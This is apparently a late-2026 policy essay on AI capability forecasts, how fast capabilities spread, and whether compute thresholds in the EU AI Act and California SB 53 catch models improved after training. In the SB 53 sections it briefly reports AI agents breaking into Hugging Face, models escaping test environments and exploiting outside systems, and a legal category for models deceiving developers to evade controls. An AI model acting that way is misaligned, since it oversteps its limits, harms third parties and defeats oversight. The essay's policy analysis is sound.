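Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts is mainly about capability. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected models to have an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a person three hours. Models reached that rate by April. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI did so in less than two years.

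Todd's errors suggest that forecasters can underestimate AI capability while overestimating its use. Todd predicted much slower progress in mathematics and competitive programming than occurred. In competitive programming, the forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, but models had reached 53% a year earlier. The only forecast Todd thinks may prove too optimistic is that the leading developers' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. This pattern is based on only a handful of predictions, however, and superforecasters underestimated revenue.

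Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast in one survey was 40% for FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7%, and was fairly close on two other tests. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Because hacking has one of the shortest complement delays, correcting that error moves the estimated date of first harm earlier by more than correcting the same error about office work would.

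In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, not accounting for slower growth in computation or faster research by AI. Both helped write the scenario they are grading, although Todd's figure of 70 to 90% is higher than theirs.

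The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timeline in November. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

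The argument rests on a comparison with mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important open problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. Ord points out, however, that AI shows little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research, because a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and has little need for new theory. This is a good reply, but checking a recipe takes expensive training runs and is slower than checking a proof. Models also did poorly when Epoch AI asked them for a new post-training technique.

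Patel's 2030 date refers to capability. Patel accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models still lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and that a system such as GPT-6 can't automate all office work.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks the loop will probably run far enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to support much confidence that the loop will continue over many orders of magnitude.

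| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
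| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |

Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different events, so someone could accept both by expecting expert-level AI in 2030 and ten years of complementary investment after it. Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree about the same event, with estimates of about 20% and more than 50%. They don't consider that difference huge, and they agree that a serious plan is needed at either figure. Erdil's 2040 doesn't show when dangers could arise inside an AI laboratory, because those don't have to wait for the rest of the economy.

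### Using the time before wide access

A large developer usually has a dangerous capability first, and most possible attackers get it later. Society can use the interval to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of steps from a capability's development to its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Rules about what developers build or release affect development and diffusion, while adaptation addresses the later steps on the assumption that the capability will spread.

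In their example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff names and contact details harder to find, which they call avoidance. It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open its most sensitive files, which is defence. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in can't trust what was stolen. They call this remedy, and for attacks on infrastructure it would include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid.

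In the timeline formula, avoidance lengthens the complement delay by making it harder for the attacker to assemble what the attack needs. Defence and remedy make an attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging if it does, but they don't change the date.

Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeat a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice, and measuring the results. They admit this can be slow, since societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A company can train its staff in a few months, but rebuilding a country's grid takes longer, so work on slow measures like that has to begin before the capability appears.

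### Why the window is short

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the interval ends. The performance that a developer gets depends on how much computation its money buys and on how well its algorithms use that computation:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. As both improve over time, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors therefore tend to find new capabilities first and stay ahead, while everyone else eventually reaches those capabilities.

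Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation needed for such classifiers halved every nine months and that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A newer analysis by Epoch AI finds that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. With the same improvement in chips, the cost would fall about 8.5-fold. If a capability first costs $100 million to train, smaller actors would have to wait as follows:

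| Budget | Wait if costs fall 3.6-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 8.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| $10,000 | 7.2 years | 4.3 years |

Measures that make AI more expensive to acquire, such as export controls on chips, lengthen these waits only a little. Doubling the cost adds about six and a half months at the slower rate and four at the faster one. Sytsma (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, using a model of actors who weigh the value of a capability against its cost. Sytsma recommends using the time to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI becomes easy to acquire.

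Most people won't have to wait even that long, because some developers publish their models' weights. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag is growing again, but it is a reason not to assume that it will keep shrinking. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

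The price of using a given capability also falls about 5- to 10-fold each year, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) confirms for benchmark tests. At that rate, an attack that needs $10,000 of computation today would cost $100 to $400 in two years. According to Epoch AI, an open model called GLM 5.3 has already turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each, after developers had published the fixes but before users received the update.

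### Lengthening the window, and losing it

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the interval an adaptation buffer and argues that trying to keep a fixed capability from ever spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls and still fail. It is more realistic to lengthen the buffer, either by delaying wide access or by forecasting the capability earlier so that preparation can start sooner. A forecast made a year ahead would extend a six-month buffer to eighteen months, though the large miss on Cybench suggests that planners shouldn't count on getting the whole year.

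An article in Lawfare supports giving defenders early access to strong models but notes that holding back a model also holds back its benefits. A head start may help defenders little where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some specialised biological tools also need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, so a small group might be the first to build a dangerous tool of that kind.

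Latent capability shortens the window further. Suppose the developer in the worked example publishes its model's weights on the first day. Defenders have access to the best closed models, which improve through larger training runs, better algorithms and enhancements. Their window runs from the day a closed model crosses the line to the day the published one does. With the growth rates for training computation and algorithms from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the window is about 31 months if enhancements add a factor of 1.5 a year, nine months if the factor is 3, and three months if it is 10.

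This calculation assumes that people can apply every enhancement to the published model. Developers keep many of their techniques secret, which gives defenders more time. But enhancements arrive in jumps, and Toner warns that the strategy could fail if a technique suddenly makes already available models much better at hacking. If somebody publishes such a technique, everyone who has downloaded a suitable model can use it the same day, and the developer can't take the weights back.

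## What the compute thresholds in law count and what they miss

To prepare for a dangerous capability before it spreads, a government has to know which models to watch. The EU and California identify them mainly by training computation, with thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California. A technique that improves a finished model with little extra computation may never cause it to exceed either threshold.

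### The case for a line

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training computation is a better first filter for regulation than a test of what a model can do, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A test of how well a model hacks, for example, can't be run until the model exists, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. Training computation is also hard to game. The company that supplies the chips can confirm how much they were used without seeing anything secret, and a developer who trains with less computation to stay below the threshold will normally get a weaker model.

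Heim and Koessler want the compute threshold used only to identify models that might be dangerous and to make developers spend money on finding out whether they are. Tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs. A government could require some safeguards as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided it can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

Heim and Koessler agree that computation is a crude measure of danger, but it can still serve well as a first filter. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer mostly just has some paperwork and testing to do. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because if it stays below the threshold, no law requires the tests that might have caught it. Latent capability produces this second kind of error, and a first filter can tolerate many false alarms but very few misses.

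### What to include in the count

Developers can estimate training computation in two ways. They can multiply the speed of the chips by the time they run, or multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. The second method gives 1.2×10^25 FLOP for a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens.

Deciding which parts of training to count is harder. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count mainly the pre-training run, for three reasons. Scaling laws link performance to pre-training computation, so they don't support a rule based on a larger total. Fine-tuning also used little computation, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Finally, many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and someone would have to measure the computation again each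 time.

The argument from size no longer holds for every model, since counting only pre-training would miss about half of Grok 4's training compute. The argument from scaling laws is also weaker than it was. These laws describe a model's prediction error, or loss, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Pre-training loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but much of the recent improvement came from later stages of training. The practical difficulty remains, though more for outside firms than for a developer that keeps records of its own training.

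Heim later helped write *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that recommends a wider count. It would include by default all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of a deployed model, and developers could exclude computation only under specific criteria. Reinforcement learning would clearly count, but a new scaffold would not, because it doesn't change the parameters.

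Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence and say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Among the makers of reasoning models they considered, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or how it divided its computation. Much of their guidance therefore rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

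A wider count also makes the total harder to predict. Suppose a developer plans a pre-training run of 7×10^25 FLOP, then spends another 4×10^25 on reinforcement learning because the early results look promising. The model stays below 10^26 FLOP if only pre-training counts, but reaches 1.1×10^26 if reinforcement learning counts too, and nobody knew this when training began. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, and want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that a model will cross the threshold.

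### The rules compared

The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) count more than pre-training compute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, gives that law's full definition. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, set the same threshold as SB 53 but did not specify which compute to count.

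| Rule | Line | Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Changes by another firm | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Included | New duties only if the change takes over one-third of the original computation | Included only when it generates training data |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
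| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Included | Apparently no duties unless that firm itself used over 10^26 | Not mentioned |

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws and California's as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The revoked order required companies to tell the government about training runs above its compute threshold, including planned ones, and to explain how they protected the model's weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

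The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has more consequences but is less rigid. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But crossing the threshold only creates a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model on other criteria. A very capable model below the threshold can therefore still face the full duties if officials notice it.

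The guidelines treat a lower threshold in the same way. They take 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can produce language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, at about 3.1×10^23 FLOP, would qualify, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech would not, because it can do just one kind of task. The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions both above and below the threshold.

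California's definition has no such exceptions. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9×10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and a model above the threshold is one even if its developer can show that it is harmless. Companies can see for themselves whether the law applies to them, but only the legislature can correct a badly chosen threshold.

### When somebody else improves the model

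Heron, the invented model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, was above the EU's threshold from the day of its release, so the EU already required its developer to assess its risks. It was well below California's threshold and remained so after the fine-tuning that later helped it find more security flaws, because that fine-tuning took only 10^23 FLOP.

In the EU, it also matters who did the fine-tuning. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of drafts of the guidelines, explains that later development by the original provider never creates a new model, whether it happens before or after release. If Heron's developer did the fine-tuning, the updated Heron is therefore still the same model in law, and the developer's duties continue to cover it.

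An outside firm takes on duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For Heron, a third is about 6.7×10^24 FLOP, or 67 times the computation used for fine-tuning. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model in the EU's high-risk class, that is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Even a firm that exceeds this limit has duties only for its own modification.

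The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold, a third of the original model's training computation, for treating an outside firm that modifies a model as a provider. Its *General FAQ* describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances, so most fine-tuning leaves outside firms free of a provider's duties. That is sensible for a company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products, but most post-training enhancements, including the training behind the first reasoning models, probably also fell far below the threshold. To trigger the duties, a modification would have to be on the scale of Grok 4's reinforcement learning, which hardly any outside firm could afford.

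SB 53 probably sets an even higher compute threshold for outside firms. Its count includes the original training run and any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model," so a lightly modified copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could still count as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation to train one. A firm that downloads the model and adds a little training seems to fall outside that definition, although no court appears to have ruled on this.

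Both laws leave most of the responsibility with the original developer. This works best for closed models, because the developer can see how customers use the model and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. If the weights are published, the developer may not know about a modification and can't undo it.

None of the three rules counts the computation used to run a finished model, so a model's total is the same whether it answers in a second or works on a problem for a week. Counting this inference compute would be difficult, because millions of people may run a model that one developer trained. Yet under Ord's rule of thumb, enough inference compute can make a model below both thresholds perform like one above them.

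### Most of this year's Claude models

Until December 2026, the case against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was mostly theoretical, because the leading American laboratories kept secret how much compute they used for training. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier of AI capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement the next day in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

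*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. These models are therefore below California's threshold even when everything the law requires is counted.

McCandlish did not name the models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, guesses that several versions of Claude Opus are below the threshold and that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. Nesov had earlier estimated about 3×10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, so if the new guess is right, the old one was at least three times too high. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of SB 53's threshold. Heim and Koessler list outside verification as an advantage of compute thresholds. That may well be true for a regulator with access to records, but verification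 is much harder for members of the public, who have only prices and published test scores to go on.

Better algorithms are part of the explanation. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to them and expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. IT之家 reports that McCandlish still considers computation an important basis for AI development. The disclosure is therefore evidence that the 10^26 threshold is not enough on its own to determine which models matter, but it is weaker evidence against counting computation at all.

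It also affects proposals for international agreements to monitor large clusters of chips. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Nesov replies that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. These figures are guesses, but the reply is sound. The leading model in January may be less dangerous than the leading model in December, and the disclosure does not show how much computation it takes to train a model with any particular dangerous capability.

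A developer can be subject to SB 53 because of one model even though most of the law doesn't apply to its other models. It must report what the law calls critical safety incidents when they involve a frontier model. For models below the compute threshold, reporting is "encouraged, but not required", according to AGORA's text. If Nesov's guess is right, Anthropic would have to report such an incident if it involved Fable, but could choose whether to report it if it involved some versions of Opus.

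### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

California said the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). IT之家 reports that McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26-operation compute threshold. This may be right, but the AI agents involved were OpenAI's, and McCandlish concedes that Anthropic doesn't know how much computation other developers use.

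SB 53 also limits reporting by the amount of harm. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

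A model that breaks into another company's network without hurting anyone or causing close to $1 billion in damage could easily fall outside all of these categories. If the Hugging Face case was like that, a compute threshold of 10^25 would not have made it reportable. Two faults in the same law can each exclude an incident, so correcting only one can make the problem look solved.

California's proposals address both the incident rule and the models the law covers. The press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) introduces the state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends wider incident reporting and mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies. The recommendations follow dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

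When duties begin also matters for accidents during testing. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is arguable whether the rules cover a model that escapes from a test before release. SB 53 applies earlier, once a developer has begun training a frontier model. It also requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. But models trained with less than 10^26 operations are exempt from those duties too.

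The legislature expected to revise the law, recognising in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might become dangerous and require further legislation. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update its definitions, but the department can't change the compute threshold itself. It must also consider how early a company can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. These criteria favour a compute threshold over a capability test, even though a capability test would be closer to what the legislature cares about.

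### Why the same line is too high and too low

Suppose a dangerous ability normally takes 2×10^26 FLOP to develop and the legal threshold is 10^26. An efficient laboratory develops the ability with 8×10^25 FLOP, so the law does not cover its model. In the same year, a less efficient company uses 1.5×10^26 FLOP to train a model without the ability, and the law covers that model even though it is harmless. Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

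Time makes the problem worse. Legislators who want to cover the leading models have to raise the line as training runs grow. If they want to cover every model with a given ability, they have to lower it as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training computation at about fourfold a year. If the computation needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year, near the low end of the estimates, a line that starts at 10^26 would have to move as follows:

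| Years | To keep up with the leading models | To keep covering the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4×10^26 | 3.3×10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6×10^27 | 1.1×10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4×10^27 | 3.7×10^24 |

After two years, the two lines are 144 times apart. If the lower line fell sixfold a year, as Epoch AI finds, it would reach 4.6×10^23 FLOP in the third year, slightly more than GPT-3 took in 2020. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that Anthropic's training runs may have grown less than outsiders thought. If so, the upper line should rise more slowly, but the lower line would still fall.

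Erben and colleagues recommend adjusting the compute threshold over time so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it hard for a compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. However, a model that drops out of the top 20 is still as capable as before. By then many more people can afford to train one like it, probably including those with the fewest resources for safety work.

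Whether that is acceptable depends on what has happened in the meantime. Heim and Koessler list several reasons for raising a threshold, including evidence that the models it covers pose little risk and that society has become better able to cope with attacks and failures. If hospitals and software companies have used the time to fix their weaknesses, a capability that was alarming two years ago may no longer justify special rules. If they haven't, raising the threshold removes a legal protection just as the capability becomes widely available. Compute figures alone can't show which has happened, so a planned increase of, say, fourfold a year would be a gamble.

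A fixed threshold also gradually takes in companies that the legislature never had in mind, because computation gets cheaper. Chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years, so a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about half as much after two years and a thirty-second as much after ten. The cost can fall faster when developers switch to less precise numbers. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones in the same time, and SB 53 counts both kinds of operation equally.

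### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal regime that would cover only developers that both develop models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which McCandlish says the company regarded as a starting point.

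David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would cover far more than frontier companies. In October, Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying the bill translates the June proposals into legislative language. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

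Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the 10^25 threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. In his view, rules meant for advanced systems would therefore impose costs on smaller and independent developers, who can absorb them less easily than large companies.

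Four invented developers show how much depends on the financial tests:

| Developer | Computation | Annual finances | 10^25 alone | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3×10^25 | $40 million revenue, $200 million research | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Efficient large laboratory | 8×10^25 | $10 billion revenue, $5 billion research | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
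| New laboratory with rich investors | 2×10^26 | $20 million revenue, $2 billion research | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties only |
| Retail chain | 5×10^24 | $50 billion revenue, little AI research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Sacks's objection is strong against a compute threshold of 10^25 alone, which would cover the start-up, but much weaker against the June proposal, which would not cover it. The new laboratory also shows why Anthropic included a spending test. SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a laboratory with huge investments and few customers would have to publish a basic report for each new model but would not need a safety framework.

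As computation gets cheaper and more software companies earn money from AI, more of them will eventually meet both of Anthropic's conditions. The proposal adjusts the revenue figure for inflation, but not for growth in the industry. A company with $500 million in AI revenue is no longer small, but it may be years behind the frontier, and a fixed set of tests and reports will cost it a larger share of its income than it costs Anthropic. The yearly review could correct this if the agency is willing to raise the criteria as well as lower them.

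The claim that the 10^25 threshold is a hundred times below the frontier looks less certain since McCandlish's disclosure. It may hold for the largest models, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the threshold. California's current threshold of 10^26 already misses these models, and a threshold of 10^27 would too.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because rules with fixed costs tend to favour companies that can already afford them. McCandlish answers that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would be newly covered. That is plausible but hard to check while the rivals keep their compute totals secret. Even if it is true, Sacks's worry about cost remains, because a rule can cover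 more of Anthropic's models and still be easier for Anthropic to afford than for other companies.

California may settle the question for its own law first. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that on 7 December Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 operations. Heron would then be above California's threshold from the day of its release. But its later improvement would hardly change its total training compute, so the new threshold would give nobody a reason to test it again.

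## Triggers that can respond to capability that appears later

A law could trigger another test of Heron without counting FLOP. It could set a date for the next test or require one whenever Heron's developer learns of an incident. Rules like these depend on somebody measuring something other than training compute, and most of them work poorly when an outsider improves a model without telling its developer.

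### Safety buffers and repeat tests

Davidson and colleagues argue that a test of a dangerous ability gives only a lower bound, because later enhancements may raise the result. They suggest a safety buffer, in which developers take protective measures, such as restricting access, while a model is still some way below the level of ability that developers consider dangerous.

Suppose the buffer is a factor of B in effective compute, and enhancements multiply effective compute by g each year. If a model tests just below the point where the protective measures start, it reaches the dangerous level after t years, where g^t = B. The next test therefore has to come within:

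t = ln(B)/ln(g)

| Buffer (B) | Lasts at 1.5-fold yearly growth | Lasts at threefold growth | Lasts at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 4 times | 3.4 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |

A fourfold buffer lasts about 15 months if Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold annual growth is right, but only about seven months at the tenfold annual rate in the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range. The developer has to test earlier than that to leave time to act on the result.

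The formula assumes steady growth, but reasoning brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests within months. That would have used up a fourfold buffer before a yearly retest. A schedule therefore needs a second trigger, such as a new technique that greatly improves similar models, and somebody has to watch for it.

Testers also have to convert the buffer into test scores. If a model's score rises by s points with each tenfold increase in training computation, a fourfold buffer equals about 0.6 × s points, which is 12 points if s is 20 and 3 points if s is 5. An enhancement that adds 10 points would nearly use up the first buffer and exceed the second by 7 points.

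Anthropic built a buffer into its 2023 policy by setting a low threshold for protective measures. Davidson and colleagues report that a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore trigger protective measures while failing most of the time. The drawback is false alarms, in which a company restricts a model that isn't dangerous and may never become so.

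A buffer also works only if testers elicit the model's capabilities well. Suppose Heron would be dangerous if it could find 60 of the hundred flaws, and its developer restricts any model that finds 40. The team that used good prompts and tools got Heron to find 45, so the restrictions would have been in place before later enhancements raised the number to 70. The testers who gave Heron a plain instruction got it to find only 20, and would have concluded that it was well below the threshold. The buffer is meant to cover techniques developed after testing, so it can't also make up for testers who don't use existing ones.

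### What companies have promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. The median company scored 18% overall and the best, Anthropic, 34%. Four of the criteria matter most for latent capability:

| Commitment | Highest score | Lowest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests at stated intervals | Anthropic, 100% | seven companies at 10% or below |
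| Match the elicitation that real attackers could manage | OpenAI, 90% | five companies at 0% |
| Allow for post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | seven companies at 10% or below |
| Track outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind, 50% | ten companies at 10% or below |

Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, chose to retest every three months, or whenever performance increased sixfold. Anthropic's policy set testing intervals in both time and computation. Most of the others did not commit to a regular schedule. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their behaviour, so some companies may test more or less often than they promised.

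A framework's wording matters more now that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But the law sets no standard for what a framework must contain. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that promised to retest its old models by a certain date could therefore be fined for missing it, but if it had never promised to retest them, it would probably not violate its framework by failing to do so.

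Since that assessment, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, releasing version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 has been in force since July (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now commits to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. By the retest formula, a six-month interval requires a buffer of about 1.7 times at threefold annual growth and 3.2 times at tenfold, so the schedule is reasonable if progress is steady.

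However, a developer can report on a model without testing it again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, focuses its main analysis of misalignment on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, and covers the company's other models in about one page. That may be enough if the others are weaker. But an older model that outsiders have improved could be stronger than it was when Anthropic last examined it.

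Regular reports can still uncover mistakes. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. The filters were off for 11 months, nearly twice the longest interval between reports, although Anthropic had introduced the reports only that February.

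Outside review would make such reports more trustworthy, because the company otherwise evaluates its own work. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

### Capability tests as legal triggers

Legislators could base duties on what a model can do instead of how much computation its training took. For example, a developer would have to protect any model that could find 40 of the hundred flaws. Such a rule would cover capable models trained efficiently enough to fall below a compute threshold, and it would exempt harmless models that took more computation to train.

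The EU's AI Act already allows something like a later trigger, since evaluations can show that a model has high-impact capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that officials will use this route much, because it is unclear which models they would evaluate or how they would divide their limited resources. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more than its status as a mere presumption suggests, because it is clear whether a model exceeds it.

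If developers run the tests themselves, the law rewards poor elicitation. A developer who gives Heron a plain instruction reports 20 flaws and takes on no duties, while one who tests it more carefully reports 45 and becomes subject to them. Legislators could specify the tools, the computation and the number of attempts, but these requirements would soon be out of date.

Thorough testing can also be expensive. Reliably finding an ability that appears once in a thousand tries takes 3,000 tries. At $50 each, roughly the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to the AI Security Institute's hardest network, they would cost $150,000. A leading laboratory could easily afford that, but it could be a serious burden for a start-up with several abilities to test.

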